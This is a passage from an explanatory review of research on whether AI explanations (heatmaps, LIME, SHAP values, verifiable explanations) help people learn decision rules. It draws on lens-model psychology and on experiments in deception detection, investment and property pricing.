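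Most of the improvement looks like extra trust. Participants agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews when they saw the real heatmap and on 73.4% when they saw the random one. Suppose that they agreed equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. With only two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with a wrong prediction is right, so a person who agrees with a share *a* of the predictions has an accuracy of

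0.87 × a + 0.13 × (1 − a)

This gives 71% for the real heatmap and 67% for the random one, within about two points of the actual results. Participants could have scored as they did with almost no ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. With the real heatmap, they were not reliably more likely to agree with right predictions than with wrong ones.

The random heatmap contained no information about the AI's decision rule, yet it produced about two-thirds of the gain. The gain from the real heatmap was only about 0.03 larger, and the two intervals overlap widely. The content of the real heatmap did have some effect, because participants agreed with the AI reliably more often when the highlights were real. They may have recognised some of the highlighted words as good reasons, but they could do that without learning to use those reasons themselves. A sentence about the AI's accuracy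 worked at least as well as the heatmap, and even a false statement that the AI was right half the time made people trust it more than no statement did.

Showing people the explanation without the prediction is a better test of whether they have learned the rule. Real heatmaps shown this way raised accuracy only slightly above the 51.1% of unaided participants. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain came from the practice reviews. One participant picked up part of the rule from them, noticing that "my" and "I" were common in the deceptive practice review and looking for those words afterwards.

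Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people the classifier's patterns before the task began. Participants studied written guidelines, explained examples or both, and then judged 20 reviews without help. They got about 60% right, while a similar classifier got 86%. Only two of the five kinds of training were reliably better than no training. In a separate set of interviews, all 12 people who had learned from examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs of deception. One such word was "Chicago", which counted because people who invent a stay tend to mention the city, whereas a real guest would mention a specific place. The highlights in the examples did not include that reason.

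In a second experiment, Lai and colleagues trained all participants and also showed some of them highlights during the task. Accuracy rose to about 70% when red and green showed which answer each word supported. Highlights that showed only which words were important gave no reliable improvement. So people seem to need to know which answer a signal supports, as one would expect if they lack the rule. But because the classifier only adds up weights, a reader can often guess its prediction by comparing the amounts of red and green. Adding the actual prediction to the coloured highlights made no significant difference. Participants may have been inferring the AI's answer from the colours more than applying its rule.

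### Small effects and an audit by a language model

The second reanalysis used data from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation on two sets of reviews gave eight effects, all between −0.02 and 0.01. The only effect clearly different from zero was negative, and it occurred when people judging beer reviews saw reasons for both possible answers. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. They argue that their method would have predicted the failure before the experiment. This is plausible, though they made the prediction after the results were known.

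An explanation may also fail to improve people's accuracy when they have more to gain. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw its answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident.

Guo and colleagues also tested explanations of a model's internal features. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, and the task was to tell which had produced a given text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Each explanation described in words one to five of the most important features.

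The information available to an ideal reasoner grew until the explanation described three features, then levelled off. The behavioural value was zero with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the decision-maker failed to extract available information. The decision-maker was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for people, so the audit demonstrates the method but is not evidence about human learning. Qwen3-14B had also written the feature descriptions, and its instructions cast it as a security analyst only when it received an explanation, so that difference in wording may have caused part of the effect.

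An explanation can tell even an ideal reasoner something new when the question is which model produced an output. Two models may produce the same text while their internal activity differs, so a report on that activity may contain evidence that the prompt and the output lack. The garbling result does not cover such a report because it assumes a single fixed model.

### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

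*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues for a stricter condition, that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI predicts whether a maze has any path from the entrance to the exit, and explains a "yes" by drawing the path. The person can check the drawn path in a moment, even though finding one may take a long search. They can then accept the answers that check out and work on the remaining mazes alone.

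This can help even if the AI is usually wrong. In another of their examples, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 10% of the time, and the explanations always show which of the AI's answers are right. Together they are right 10% + 80% × 90% = 82% of the time.

Highlights rarely allow this kind of checking. They can when a highlighted sentence in a trusted source states the answer, such as where Albert Einstein was born. But if an AI highlights a review's praise for a film's special effects, readers still can't tell whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Judging the AI's reason isn't enough either, because an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one.

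Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let the person check the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the pair did not do better than either alone. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but it depends on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations let people check the answer. Also, four of the first five tasks were question-answering tasks and the fifth was a maze, so something else about these tasks might explain the results.

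Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without revealing whether the answer is right, because it may help people make better use of the information in the case or of their own knowledge. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, but it might lead a doctor to rely more on what she has seen of the patient. This shows that an explanation doesn't have to help people verify the answer to be useful. Their reanalysis supports the point less strongly, because random highlights produced most of the gain in the deception task.

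The two sides also define success differently. Fok and Weld look for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Guo and colleagues count any improvement over showing the prediction by itself. Participants with real heatmaps gained 0.10 but remained well below the AI's 87%, which meets Guo and colleagues' standard but not Fok and Weld's.

The garbling result applies to the maze. The AI works out the path from the maze, so an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would not need to be shown the path. Seeing it helps people because they search slowly. Helping people verify the AI's answer is probably the most dependable way for an explanation to improve a single decision, but people still have to do the checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants found errors by comparing the AI's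 explanations with the evidence. In the scheduling study, eye tracking suggests that participants let the explanation replace their own checking.

Verifying each answer matters less when the goal is to teach people a rule. Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and accept that explanations may convey patterns that people can use in later cases. Someone could learn from 50 explained videos that a flickering face suggests a fake, even if none of the explanations proved that its own video was fake. But the learner needs to find out whether the rule is right and where it stops working. For example, an AI may count the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review, but Lai and colleagues point out that in a review of a New York hotel it may be part of a specific comparison, and specific details are typical of genuine reviews. A person who knew why the AI counted the word could work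 that out, while someone who had only seen it highlighted in red would probably mistake a genuine review for a fake one.

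## What happens when people are told how to weigh the evidence?

Decades before explainable AI, psychologists tested the most direct way to teach people a decision rule. They asked people to make a series of judgments from a few signals, told them how much each signal should count, and then measured their judgments again. Most of these experiments involved no AI, so participants could not improve by copying an AI's answers.

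The work grew out of Egon Brunswik's research on perception, which Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in 1955. In the standard experiment, participants predict an outcome from signals imperfectly related to it. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* describes a version in which people predict the weather from up to three of four possible signals and find out after each prediction whether they were right.

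### The lens model

Brunswik's lens model treats the truth and a person's judgment as separate functions of the same signals. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with a study by Einhorn. Physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from patients' biopsy slides, and Einhorn compared their judgments with how many months each patient survived. To apply the model, a researcher finds the weighted sum of the slide's characteristics that best predicts survival and the one that best predicts the physician's judgments, then compares the two.

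Tucker published the standard form of the comparison, the lens model equation, in 1964:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Every term is a correlation, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation.

| Term | Name | What it correlates |
|---|---|---|
| r | Accuracy, or achievement | The person's judgments and the truth |
| Re | Predictability of the task | The truth and the weighted sum that best predicts it |
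| Rs | Consistency | The person's judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts them |
| G | Matching | The two weighted sums |
| C | Unmodelled knowledge | What the two weighted sums leave unexplained |

G measures how well the person's weights fit the task. Suppose that flats sell for about what the earlier pricing rule gives, with 2 for each square metre and 30 for a balcony. Suppose also that areas have a standard deviation of 10 square metres and that half the flats have a balcony, whatever their size. An estate agent who weights area correctly but ignores balconies has a G of 0.80. An agent who misreads the balcony's SHAP value and adds 15 instead of 30 has a G of 0.96. Moderate errors therefore lower G only a little, and errors of scale don't lower it at all, so an agent who halved both weights would still have a G of 1.

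Rs is meant to measure how consistently people apply their own rule, but someone who consistently applied a rule that isn't a weighted sum would also get a low value. C is above zero when a person knows something relevant that the weighted sums leave out, such as a signal nobody recorded.

### Knowing the weights and applying them

Suppose that C is 0 and that Re and Rs are both 0.8. The equation then gives the following accuracies.

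| Agent | G | Rs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Learns better weights | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Keeps the old weights but applies them perfectly steadily | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Does both | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

A computer that applied the true weights without error would score 0.80. Learning almost perfect weights closes less than half the gap between the agent's original score and 0.80, because she still prices similar flats differently from one day to the next. An explanation could teach people an AI's weights without making them apply those weights more consistently. The participants in the deepfake experiment also seem to have been inconsistent in their judgments.

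Steadiness can have a drawback if the person knows something the recorded signals don't show. Suppose the agent in the first row also notices damp and traffic noise, giving her a C of 0.3. This adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.11 to her accuracy, for a total of 0.56. If she then followed her own weights for area and balcony exactly, Rs would rise to 1 and the last term of the equation would fall to zero. Her accuracy would still be 0.56, because the loss of what she had noticed would cancel the gain from consistency.

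### How well people do

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined five decades of lens model studies. The published version (2008) covers 249 judgment tasks from 86 papers. In the Brunswik Society's 2007 newsletter, Karelaia and Hogarth reported 5,079 participants and about 303,000 judgments.

Their earlier working paper, which used a slightly different set of studies, reports an average accuracy of 0.55. Matching averaged 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and unmodelled knowledge 0.05. With these averages in the equation, perfect weights would raise accuracy about as much as perfect consistency. But the median for matching was 0.91, so in about half of the tasks people's weights were already close to the right ones and teaching them better weights could help only a little.

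Researchers can estimate how much accuracy people lose through inconsistency by replacing each person with a model of their judgments. The model uses the person's own weights, right or wrong, but applies them the same way every time. In the working paper, these models would have had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people they imitated. In the revised data, people did better than their own models in only 30 of 236 comparisons. The models' advantage was only 0.01 for experts, compared with 0.11 for novices. Experts also had more unmodelled knowledge (0.17 compared with 0.03), which a model of their weights leaves out.

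Some of the apparent shortfall comes from measurement error. Researchers estimate a person's weights from a limited number of judgments, and errors in the data make the match look worse than it is. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for such problems in 31 studies, the lens model values went up, and so did the advantage of replacing people with models of their judgments.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that matching fell from an average of 0.88 in tasks with two or three signals to 0.71 in tasks with more than three, while consistency barely changed. Instruction about weights can therefore help most when there are many signals, as there usually are when people work with an AI. The number of signals may not fully explain the drop, because tasks with more signals also tended to have overlapping signals, which make the right weights harder to find.

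### What kind of feedback helps

Researchers have told participants several different things between one round of judgments and the next. An estate agent might hear that:

- the last flat sold for 250 (outcome feedback)
- a square metre adds 2 to the price and a balcony adds 30 (task information)
- she has been adding only 10 for a balcony (information about her own weights)
- her prices have a correlation of 0.45 with the sale prices (information about the match between her judgments and the task)

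Papers differ in what they mean by "cognitive feedback". Some psychologists use the term for everything on this list except outcome feedback, while Karelaia and Hogarth use it only for information about a person's own weights.

The working paper gives the average gain in accuracy between the first and last rounds of the learning studies. Some tasks combined several kinds of feedback, so they count in more than one row.

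| Feedback | Tasks | Accuracy at the start | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcome | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Own weights | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

People given task information improved the most, but they also started lowest and had the most room to improve. They finished at about 0.52, below the 0.59 for people who had practised without feedback. The studies differed in too many ways for these raw gains to show which kind of feedback works best.

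Karelaia and Hogarth therefore adjusted for the starting level and for features of the task, and found that task information added about 0.1 to G × Rs, the part of accuracy that depends on the person. With a predictability of 0.8, that would raise accuracy by about 0.08. They found no reliable benefit from outcome feedback or from information about people's own weights. They also found no reliable effect of task information on accuracy itself, so the evidence for it is a modest effect on one measure.

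In the revised analysis, outcome feedback on its own made people less consistent and did not improve how they weighed the evidence, probably because single outcomes are noisy. An estate agent who sees one flat with a balcony sell cheaply may give balconies less weight, then more again after the next sale.

### Experiments that separated the kinds of feedback

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of unequal starting points. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, asked 133 undergraduates to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later, four of the five groups received feedback, and all the students made the predictions again. One group received task information, another received information about their own weights, a third received both, and a fourth received both of these and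 also learned how well their judgments matched the task.

All the groups with task information did better than the group without feedback. Information about their own weights did not help students, either alone or combined with task information, though with about 27 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Students' ratings of how understandable and helpful the feedback was did not differ between groups, so the ratings would not have revealed which kind worked.

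Youmans and Stone (2005), in *To thy own self be true*, had participants estimate the incomes of people who had answered the General Social Survey, an American opinion survey, then gave them feedback and had them estimate again. Task information, which included the right weights, made participants more accurate, mainly because their estimates became less spread out and they applied their rules more consistently, rather than because their relative weights improved.

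A few facts about someone predict only part of their income, so the best estimates vary less than actual incomes do. If predictability is 0.8, they should vary only 0.8 times as much. People who don't allow for this make estimates that are too extreme, even if they put everyone in the right order. The lens model equation doesn't capture this mistake, because increasing the spread of the estimates proportionally doesn't change their correlation with actual incomes. A payoff based on squared error, like the one in the deepfake analysis, does penalise it.

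The result on consistency seems to conflict with the revised meta-analysis, where consistency was the part of judgment that improved least with learning. This may be because most of the learning studies in the working paper used outcome feedback, which tends to make people keep changing how they weigh the evidence. People given fixed weights have less reason to do that.

Youmans and Stone also differ from Balzer and colleagues on whether people benefit from being told how they weigh the evidence themselves. In the income study, this information did little alone, but combining it with task information improved accuracy the most. The two experiments used different tasks and analysed accuracy differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. If the income result holds more widely, explaining an AI's rule might work better when the explanation also compares it with the rule the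 person has been using.

People may also need cases to practise on. In the Brunswik Society newsletter, Robert Hamm describes a study in which more than 60 students, most of them training for clinical work, learned to tell apart six causes of chest pain. Some tutorials listed how typical each sign was of each disease, or which signs separated two similar diseases, but the largest difference was between tutorials that included example cases and a textbook extract without any. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact ranking of the tutorials means little.

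### Lessons for AI explanations

These experiments show that people can sometimes make better judgments after being told how the signals relate to the truth. An AI explanation is most like this instruction when it states the AI's rule for all cases. A feature attribution for one case conveys much less of the rule.

Task information also describes the world, while an explanation describes an AI. In many of the laboratory tasks, researchers used a formula to generate the truth from the signals, so the weights they taught were correct by construction. An AI's weights are estimates, so if its matching is 0.85, an agent who starts at 0.70 would gain by adopting them, but one who starts at 0.90 would lose.

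The laboratory tasks also left out much of the difficulty of noticing and reading signals. Of the 256 tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth sorted by number of signals, 159 had only two or three. Researchers usually supplied the signals' values, and participants had to work them out in only 40 tasks. Among tasks with more than three signals, people who worked out the values had better weights than people who were given them (0.80 compared with 0.67), but were less consistent (0.75 compared with 0.83). The tasks differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that working out the values improved people's weights.

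The older experiments are a cleaner test of whether people learned to use the evidence, because participants had no AI answer to follow. Many of Lai and Tan's participants seem to have improved just by agreeing with the AI. But the income study shows that, even without an AI, a gain in accuracy does not prove that people changed the relative weights they gave to the signals. Researchers have to measure those weights directly, both in experiments like these and in studies of AI explanations.

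An AI's answer can supply consistency that people lack. Balla's dissertation on combining human and machine forecasts describes machines as more consistent than people and better at extracting regular patterns from data. Alex Kirlik's group built a tool that combines human and machine judgment for experts in fantasy baseball, a game in which players bid for real athletes. According to the Brunswik Society newsletter, the experts could adjust a model's prediction of each athlete's value, and the software automatically made their adjustments less extreme. Experts with the tool predicted better than similar experts without it. Because the software made the correction, the result doesn't show that the experts would predict any better after the tool was taken away.

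## Do explanations change the weight people give to each signal?

Psychologists who taught people the right weights could check whether those people's weights had changed. Bauer and colleagues did the same for AI explanations in two experiments, measuring how much weight people gave each signal before and after working with an AI. A comparison group saw the same AI predictions without explanations, which separates the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

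In both experiments, explanations moved people's weights towards the AI's, and some of the change remained after the explanations stopped. Predictions alone produced no significant lasting change. But in the first experiment, people who saw explanations later made worse decisions.

### The investment game

In Study 1, 607 people recruited through Prolific played an investment game online. In each round, the participant chose whether to keep 10 units of money or invest them with a borrower. Investing returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were students from an earlier study at a German university, who had already decided whether to repay.

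Participants saw ten facts about each borrower. Five were personality traits, such as agreeableness and openness. The others were competitiveness, patience, gender, whether the borrower had younger siblings, and whether the borrower had older siblings. The researchers chose facts with no obvious link to repaying so that participants would not start with strong beliefs about them.

The game had three stages:

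1. Participants made 10 decisions without help.
2. They made 20 decisions about new borrowers and saw the AI's prediction of whether each one would repay. For 301 participants an explanation accompanied the prediction, and for the other 306 it did not.
3. They made 10 more decisions without help. These were the borrowers from the first stage in a new order, though nobody told the participants so.

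Participants never found out between rounds whether a borrower had repaid. They knew that the AI used only the ten facts on their own screen. The experiment therefore tests how people use evidence they already have.

The explanations came from LIME and appeared as a coloured bar beside each fact. A green bar meant that the fact counted towards repayment, a red bar meant that it counted against, and a longer bar meant stronger evidence. High competitiveness produced the most strongly negative values and patience produced positive ones, while agreeableness barely affected the AI's predictions. The screen showed no numbers, and it gave the prediction as a plain statement of whether the borrower would most likely repay.

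Bauer and colleagues inferred each group's weights by using regression to find the weighted sum of the facts that best predicted who invested with whom. A weight of −0.035 for competitiveness means people were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to invest when a borrower's competitiveness was one standard deviation higher and the other facts were the same.

### How the weights changed

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz give the weights at each stage in the study's online appendix. The table shows the weights people gave to the three traits most relevant here and to the AI's prediction.

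| Signal | Group | Before | With the AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Predictions only | −0.039 | −0.020 | −0.044 |
| Competitiveness | Explanations | −0.035 | −0.096 | −0.087 |
| Patience | Predictions only | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Patience | Explanations | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Agreeableness | Predictions only | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| Agreeableness | Explanations | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
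| AI's prediction | Predictions only | – | 0.224 | – |
| AI's prediction | Explanations | – | 0.164 | – |

People who saw only the AI's predictions gave less weight to the borrower's traits while the AI was available and relied on its predictions instead. Once the AI was no longer available, they returned to roughly their original weights.

Bauer and colleagues report that explanations raised the weight people gave to competitiveness by 240% and to patience by 95%, and lowered the weight they gave to agreeableness by 45%. People also gave the AI's prediction 27% less weight when it came with an explanation.

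The percentages for the three traits are easy to misread because each one is the difference between the explanation group's change and the predictions-only group's change, as a share of the explanation group's starting weight. This makes little difference for competitiveness, because the explanation group's weight nearly tripled. But its weight on patience fell slightly, from 0.037 to 0.029, so the 95% "rise" means that the weight fell much further in the predictions-only group. Subtracting the figures in the table gives a rise about half that size, probably because the researchers' combined regression adjusts for other variables differently. The result for patience during the second stage is therefore less reliable than the result for competitiveness.

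After the AI was removed, the explanation group's weights on competitiveness and patience were 149% and 59% higher than at the start. These figures measure change within the group, so they aren't comparable with the earlier 240% and 95%. Calculated the same way as those earlier figures, the lasting effects were about 137% for competitiveness and 97% for patience. A little over half of the effect on competitiveness remained, as did all of the effect on patience.

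The pattern was different for agreeableness, the trait participants had relied on most. The bars showed that the AI hardly used it, and participants almost stopped using it while they could see the bars. When the bars disappeared, they gave it nearly as much weight as before.

A separate test that doesn't rely on the regressions supports this pattern. Just before and just after the second stage, participants chose three traits they wanted to see for one more borrower. In the explanation group, the share who chose competitiveness rose from 56.5% to 74.1%. The share who chose patience rose less clearly, from 20.6% to 28.2%, and the share who chose agreeableness didn't change significantly. Participants who saw only predictions made much the same choices both times.

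Bauer and colleagues interpret the difference between the traits as confirmation bias. Participants already thought that competitive borrowers were a poor risk and patient ones a good risk, so the bars for those traits strengthened their beliefs. The bars for agreeableness contradicted their beliefs, and participants followed those bars only while they were on the screen.

Some of this may be simply because a long red bar is more noticeable and memorable than a very short one. The instructions may also have drawn attention to competitiveness, because their example was a long red bar beside "highly competitive". The first study can't separate these possibilities, which is one reason the second study measured beliefs directly.

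### Why decisions got worse

The two groups began with the same accuracy and then moved apart.

| Group | Before | With the AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The AI was right about 69% of the time, so both groups would have done better by copying it. The people who saw explanations ended up less accurate than they were before they encountered the AI.

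Most of the damage in the second stage came from cases where the AI predicted repayment even though the borrower had the highest level of competitiveness. People with explanations refused to invest in 46.5% of these cases, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. In both groups, the share of correct decisions was almost the same as the share who invested, which implies that nearly all of these predictions were right. With other borrowers, the two groups overruled the AI about equally often (23.0% with explanations and 19.4% without). The explanations hadn't made people think the AI was less accurate, since both groups guessed that it was right a little over 70% of the time.

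Participants seem to have counted competitiveness twice. Suppose the AI starts from an average repayment chance of 70%, subtracts 25 points because a borrower is highly competitive, and adds 15 because he is patient. That gives 60%, so it predicts that he will repay. A participant sees this prediction and a long red bar for competitiveness. If she treats the bar as a new reason for doubt and subtracts another 25 points, she arrives at 35% and keeps her money, even though the AI had already accounted for his competitiveness. The screen made this mistake easy because it didn't show the 60% or how many points each trait added or subtracted.

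Anyone who uses feature attributions can make the same mistake. In the pricing model from the first section, an agent sees a price of 260 for a flat and a SHAP value of +20 for its area. If she thinks "and it's a large flat, so it should cost more", she is counting the area twice, because the 260 already includes the 20.

Double counting can't explain the errors that remained in the third stage, when participants had no prediction to adjust. The explanation group had kept a stronger belief about one trait, competitiveness. In that stage, they invested with the most competitive borrowers in 44.7% of cases, compared with 54.7% in the other group, while the two groups treated all other borrowers almost identically.

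That belief can move closer to the AI's rule and still lead to worse decisions, because a list of attributions doesn't show how signals combine. The AI in this study was built from decision trees, in which the effect of one trait can depend on another. Suppose borrowers are either competitive or not and either patient or not, with all four combinations equally common. Those who are both competitive and impatient repay 30% of the time, and everyone else repays 80% of the time. The best rule is to refuse only the competitive and impatient borrowers, which is right 77.5% of the time.

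A participant who sees red bars beside competitiveness may conclude that competitive borrowers are a bad risk and refuse them all. She then gives competitiveness a negative weight, as the AI does on average. But because she has learned only part of the rule, she also turns away competitive borrowers who are patient, and she is right only 62.5% of the time. She would have been right 67.5% of the time if she had ignored the traits and invested with everyone.

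About 79% of the real borrowers repaid, so always investing would have been right more often than the AI was. The most competitive borrowers repaid almost as often as the rest (77.4% compared with 79.8%). Anything that made participants more suspicious was therefore likely to cost them money, even if the red bars accurately showed the AI's rule. With borrowers who mostly kept the money, the same change in weights might have raised accuracy. So the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about explanations in general, but the study does show that people can adopt part of an AI's rule without gaining from it.

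### Property professionals

Study 2 switched to a realistic task, in which 153 people from the German property industry, with an average of 13.8 years' experience, estimated the asking price per square metre of real flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and whether the district's share of Green party voters was below, at or above the city average.

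This time the researchers asked people directly how much weight they gave each feature. For each of four flats, participants used sliders to say how many euros each of the three features added to or took from an average price of €9,600. They then priced eight other flats with no help, with the AI's price, or with the AI's price and a SHAP value in euros for each feature. Finally, they set the sliders again for the first four flats.

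People who had seen SHAP values changed their beliefs by an average of €299 per feature, compared with €165 for those who had seen only the AI's price and €166 for those who had worked alone. Those who worked alone had no new information, so their changes reflect the ordinary inconsistency that lens model researchers had found in human judgment. That inconsistency accounts for more than half of the €299, and the explanations added about €134.

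The added movement in beliefs was towards the AI. Bauer and colleagues modelled each later belief as a mixture of the person's earlier belief and the SHAP values they had seen. Explanations increased the SHAP values' share by about 25 percentage points and reduced the earlier belief's share by about as much. For example, an agent who thought a high share of Green voters added €200, then saw SHAP values averaging €650, would move about a quarter of the way, to roughly €310. People who had seen only the AI's price showed no reliable movement towards the SHAP values behind it.

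So experienced people also learn from attributions, though they kept most of their earlier views after seeing eight explained flats. They learned nothing detectable about the features from a predicted price alone, which fits the first study and is the best evidence so far that explanations can do something predictions can't. The comparison with SHAP values doesn't show whether the experts' new beliefs were more accurate.

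### Explanations that agree with what people believe

Study 2 recorded each person's earlier beliefs, so it could test for confirmation bias more directly. The researchers counted an explanation as confirming if it pointed in the same direction as the person's earlier belief, for example if both indicated that a balcony raised the price. About half of the explanations were confirming. The table shows how much the SHAP values influenced people's later beliefs, where 0 means no influence and 1 means that a belief moved by one euro for every euro of difference in the SHAP value.

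| Confidence in the earlier belief | Explanation disagreed | Explanation agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Confident and unconfident people equally followed explanations that agreed with them, but confident people largely resisted explanations that disagreed. Among unconfident people, who held about two-thirds of the beliefs in the study, the difference in how much they followed the two kinds of explanation was too small to be reliable.

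The definition of agreement is loose. An agent who believes that a balcony adds €100 and sees a SHAP value of €1,500 counts as confirmed. When Bauer and colleagues repeat the test in the appendix with a stricter rule, under which the SHAP value must also be close to the earlier belief, the overall effect disappears. Confident people still respond more to explanations that agree with them, but unconfident people respond more to those that contradict them. The evidence therefore supports a confirmation effect only for confident beliefs.

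It is also debatable whether this effect is a bias. Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with them. That is true if the person already knows how reliable the AI is, but these participants had only a short description of its performance and received no feedback on its price predictions. They could reasonably judge the AI by whether it got familiar things right. If an experienced real estate agent is sure that balconies raise prices, and the AI's explanation shows them lowering prices, she has reason to doubt the AI.

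The effect is still a problem for passing on an AI's rule, because the people an explanation would help most, those who are sure of a wrong weight, are the least likely to accept it. Bauer and colleagues also warn that explanations could make decisions within a group less alike. They imagine a hiring AI that counts being a woman against an applicant. Recruiters who already hold that prejudice would become surer of it, while the others would ignore the explanation. Neither experiment tested this.

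People may not read an explanation closely when they agree with the AI's answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an experiment on AI decision support, found signs that people skipped the details when the task was easy and the AI's suggestion matched their first choice. If the property experts did the same, closer reading does not explain why confirming explanations influenced them more.

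### Carrying a weight into the wrong city

At the end of Study 2, each participant priced one flat in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany, without any help. The AI had not been trained on Chemnitz prices, and the researchers' analysis found that different features mattered most there. The instructions had told participants that the explanations applied to Germany's largest cities. Participants' average estimates, in euros per square metre, were as follows.

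| Share of Green voters in the district | No AI | AI's price only | Price and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,752 | 5,141 | 3,140 |
| High | 5,231 | 4,600 | 6,092 |

In the SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters added about €652 to the AI's price and a low share subtracted about €613, a difference of €1,265. In Chemnitz, a cheaper city, the experts who had seen those values put the difference at €2,952, more than twice as much. The effect came mainly from the people whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most during the study.

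These averages are imprecise because only 59 participants saw explanations and each priced just one Chemnitz flat, leaving about 20 people for each type of district. The statistical evidence is stronger for districts with few Green voters than for those with many. The experiment shows that explanations in one market can change people's price estimates in another. It does not show that explanations made those estimates less accurate, because accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

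*Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) proposes to remedy this by first explaining the AI's weights for one task and then explaining how they change for a related one. Body mass index, for instance, might count equally towards the risk of heart disease and of diabetes, while chest pain counts more towards heart disease. Someone who has learned the first set of weights then needs to learn only the changes, and the method keeps these few. For the flats, this could mean explaining that a balcony has the same effect in Chemnitz as in Frankfurt but that the share of Green voters counts for much less in Chemnitz.

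Wang and colleagues tested the method on health risks and on air pollution. People who received its explanations understood the AI's second set of decisions better than people who received two separate explanations or an explanation of only one task. They also recalled the weights better, although the method demanded more mental effort. The tests measured how well people understood the AI, so they don't show whether people would make better decisions of their own.

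### How far the results reach

"After" in these experiments means a few minutes later. Study 1 took about 27 minutes, so it can't show whether the new weights would last for a week. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of how people understand different explanations, also found that participants kept using the weights they had learned for a while after the explanation was gone. Their task was to work out what change to a case would alter the AI's prediction. Some also reused the change that had worked in the previous case, even though it might not fit the new one.

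In Study 1's regressions, the LIME value for most traits rose and fell almost exactly with the trait itself, so the researchers could not fully separate a reaction to the bar from a reaction to the trait. They declined to interpret four of the ten facts, including gender, because the two groups might have weighed them differently from the start. A weighted sum also can't show whether participants had learned how traits combine. The sliders in Study 2 avoid these problems, but they record what people say a balcony is worth, which may differ from how people use it when they price a flat. The task was also much simpler than most work with an AI, since only three features changed.

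Both studies used explanations of single predictions. Bauer and colleagues suggest that explaining the AI's whole rule might reduce selective reading, because people would not have to infer the rule from separate cases. Such an explanation would also be more like the task information that helped people in the older experiments.

The lack of feedback may matter most. Bauer and colleagues left it out to isolate the effect of the explanations, and because employers and lenders often wait months to learn how a decision turned out. But participants who saw only red bars had no way to discover that highly competitive borrowers usually repaid. In *Tell me more, tell me more* (Förster, Broder and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, 573 participants first guessed which city a Street View photograph came from, then saw the AI's answer, with or without an explanation. Explanations improved learning among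 people who knew less to begin with, apparently because they found the feedback more informative. This shows that explanations can improve learning when people commit to an answer first, but it doesn't isolate the value of feedback, since everyone received it.

The content of the explanation may matter too. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues (2025) found that people chose exercises better on their own after seeing contrastive explanations, which compare one option with another, than after seeing explanations of the AI's choice alone.

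Explanations may also teach more when people have trouble finding the evidence. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans in two experiments. Novices who had an AI's help during training were later more accurate without it. The AI gave them a probability of cancer and highlighted the related features of the scan, so we can't tell from this result alone how much the highlights contributed. They may have mattered a lot, because a novice may not know which part of a scan to look at, whereas participants in the investment game could read all ten facts on the screen and only had to weigh them. But help during training led to more shared errors than help during diagnosis, so a group of doctors trained this way would gain less from pooling their opinions.

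## Do explanations aimed at what people miss work better?

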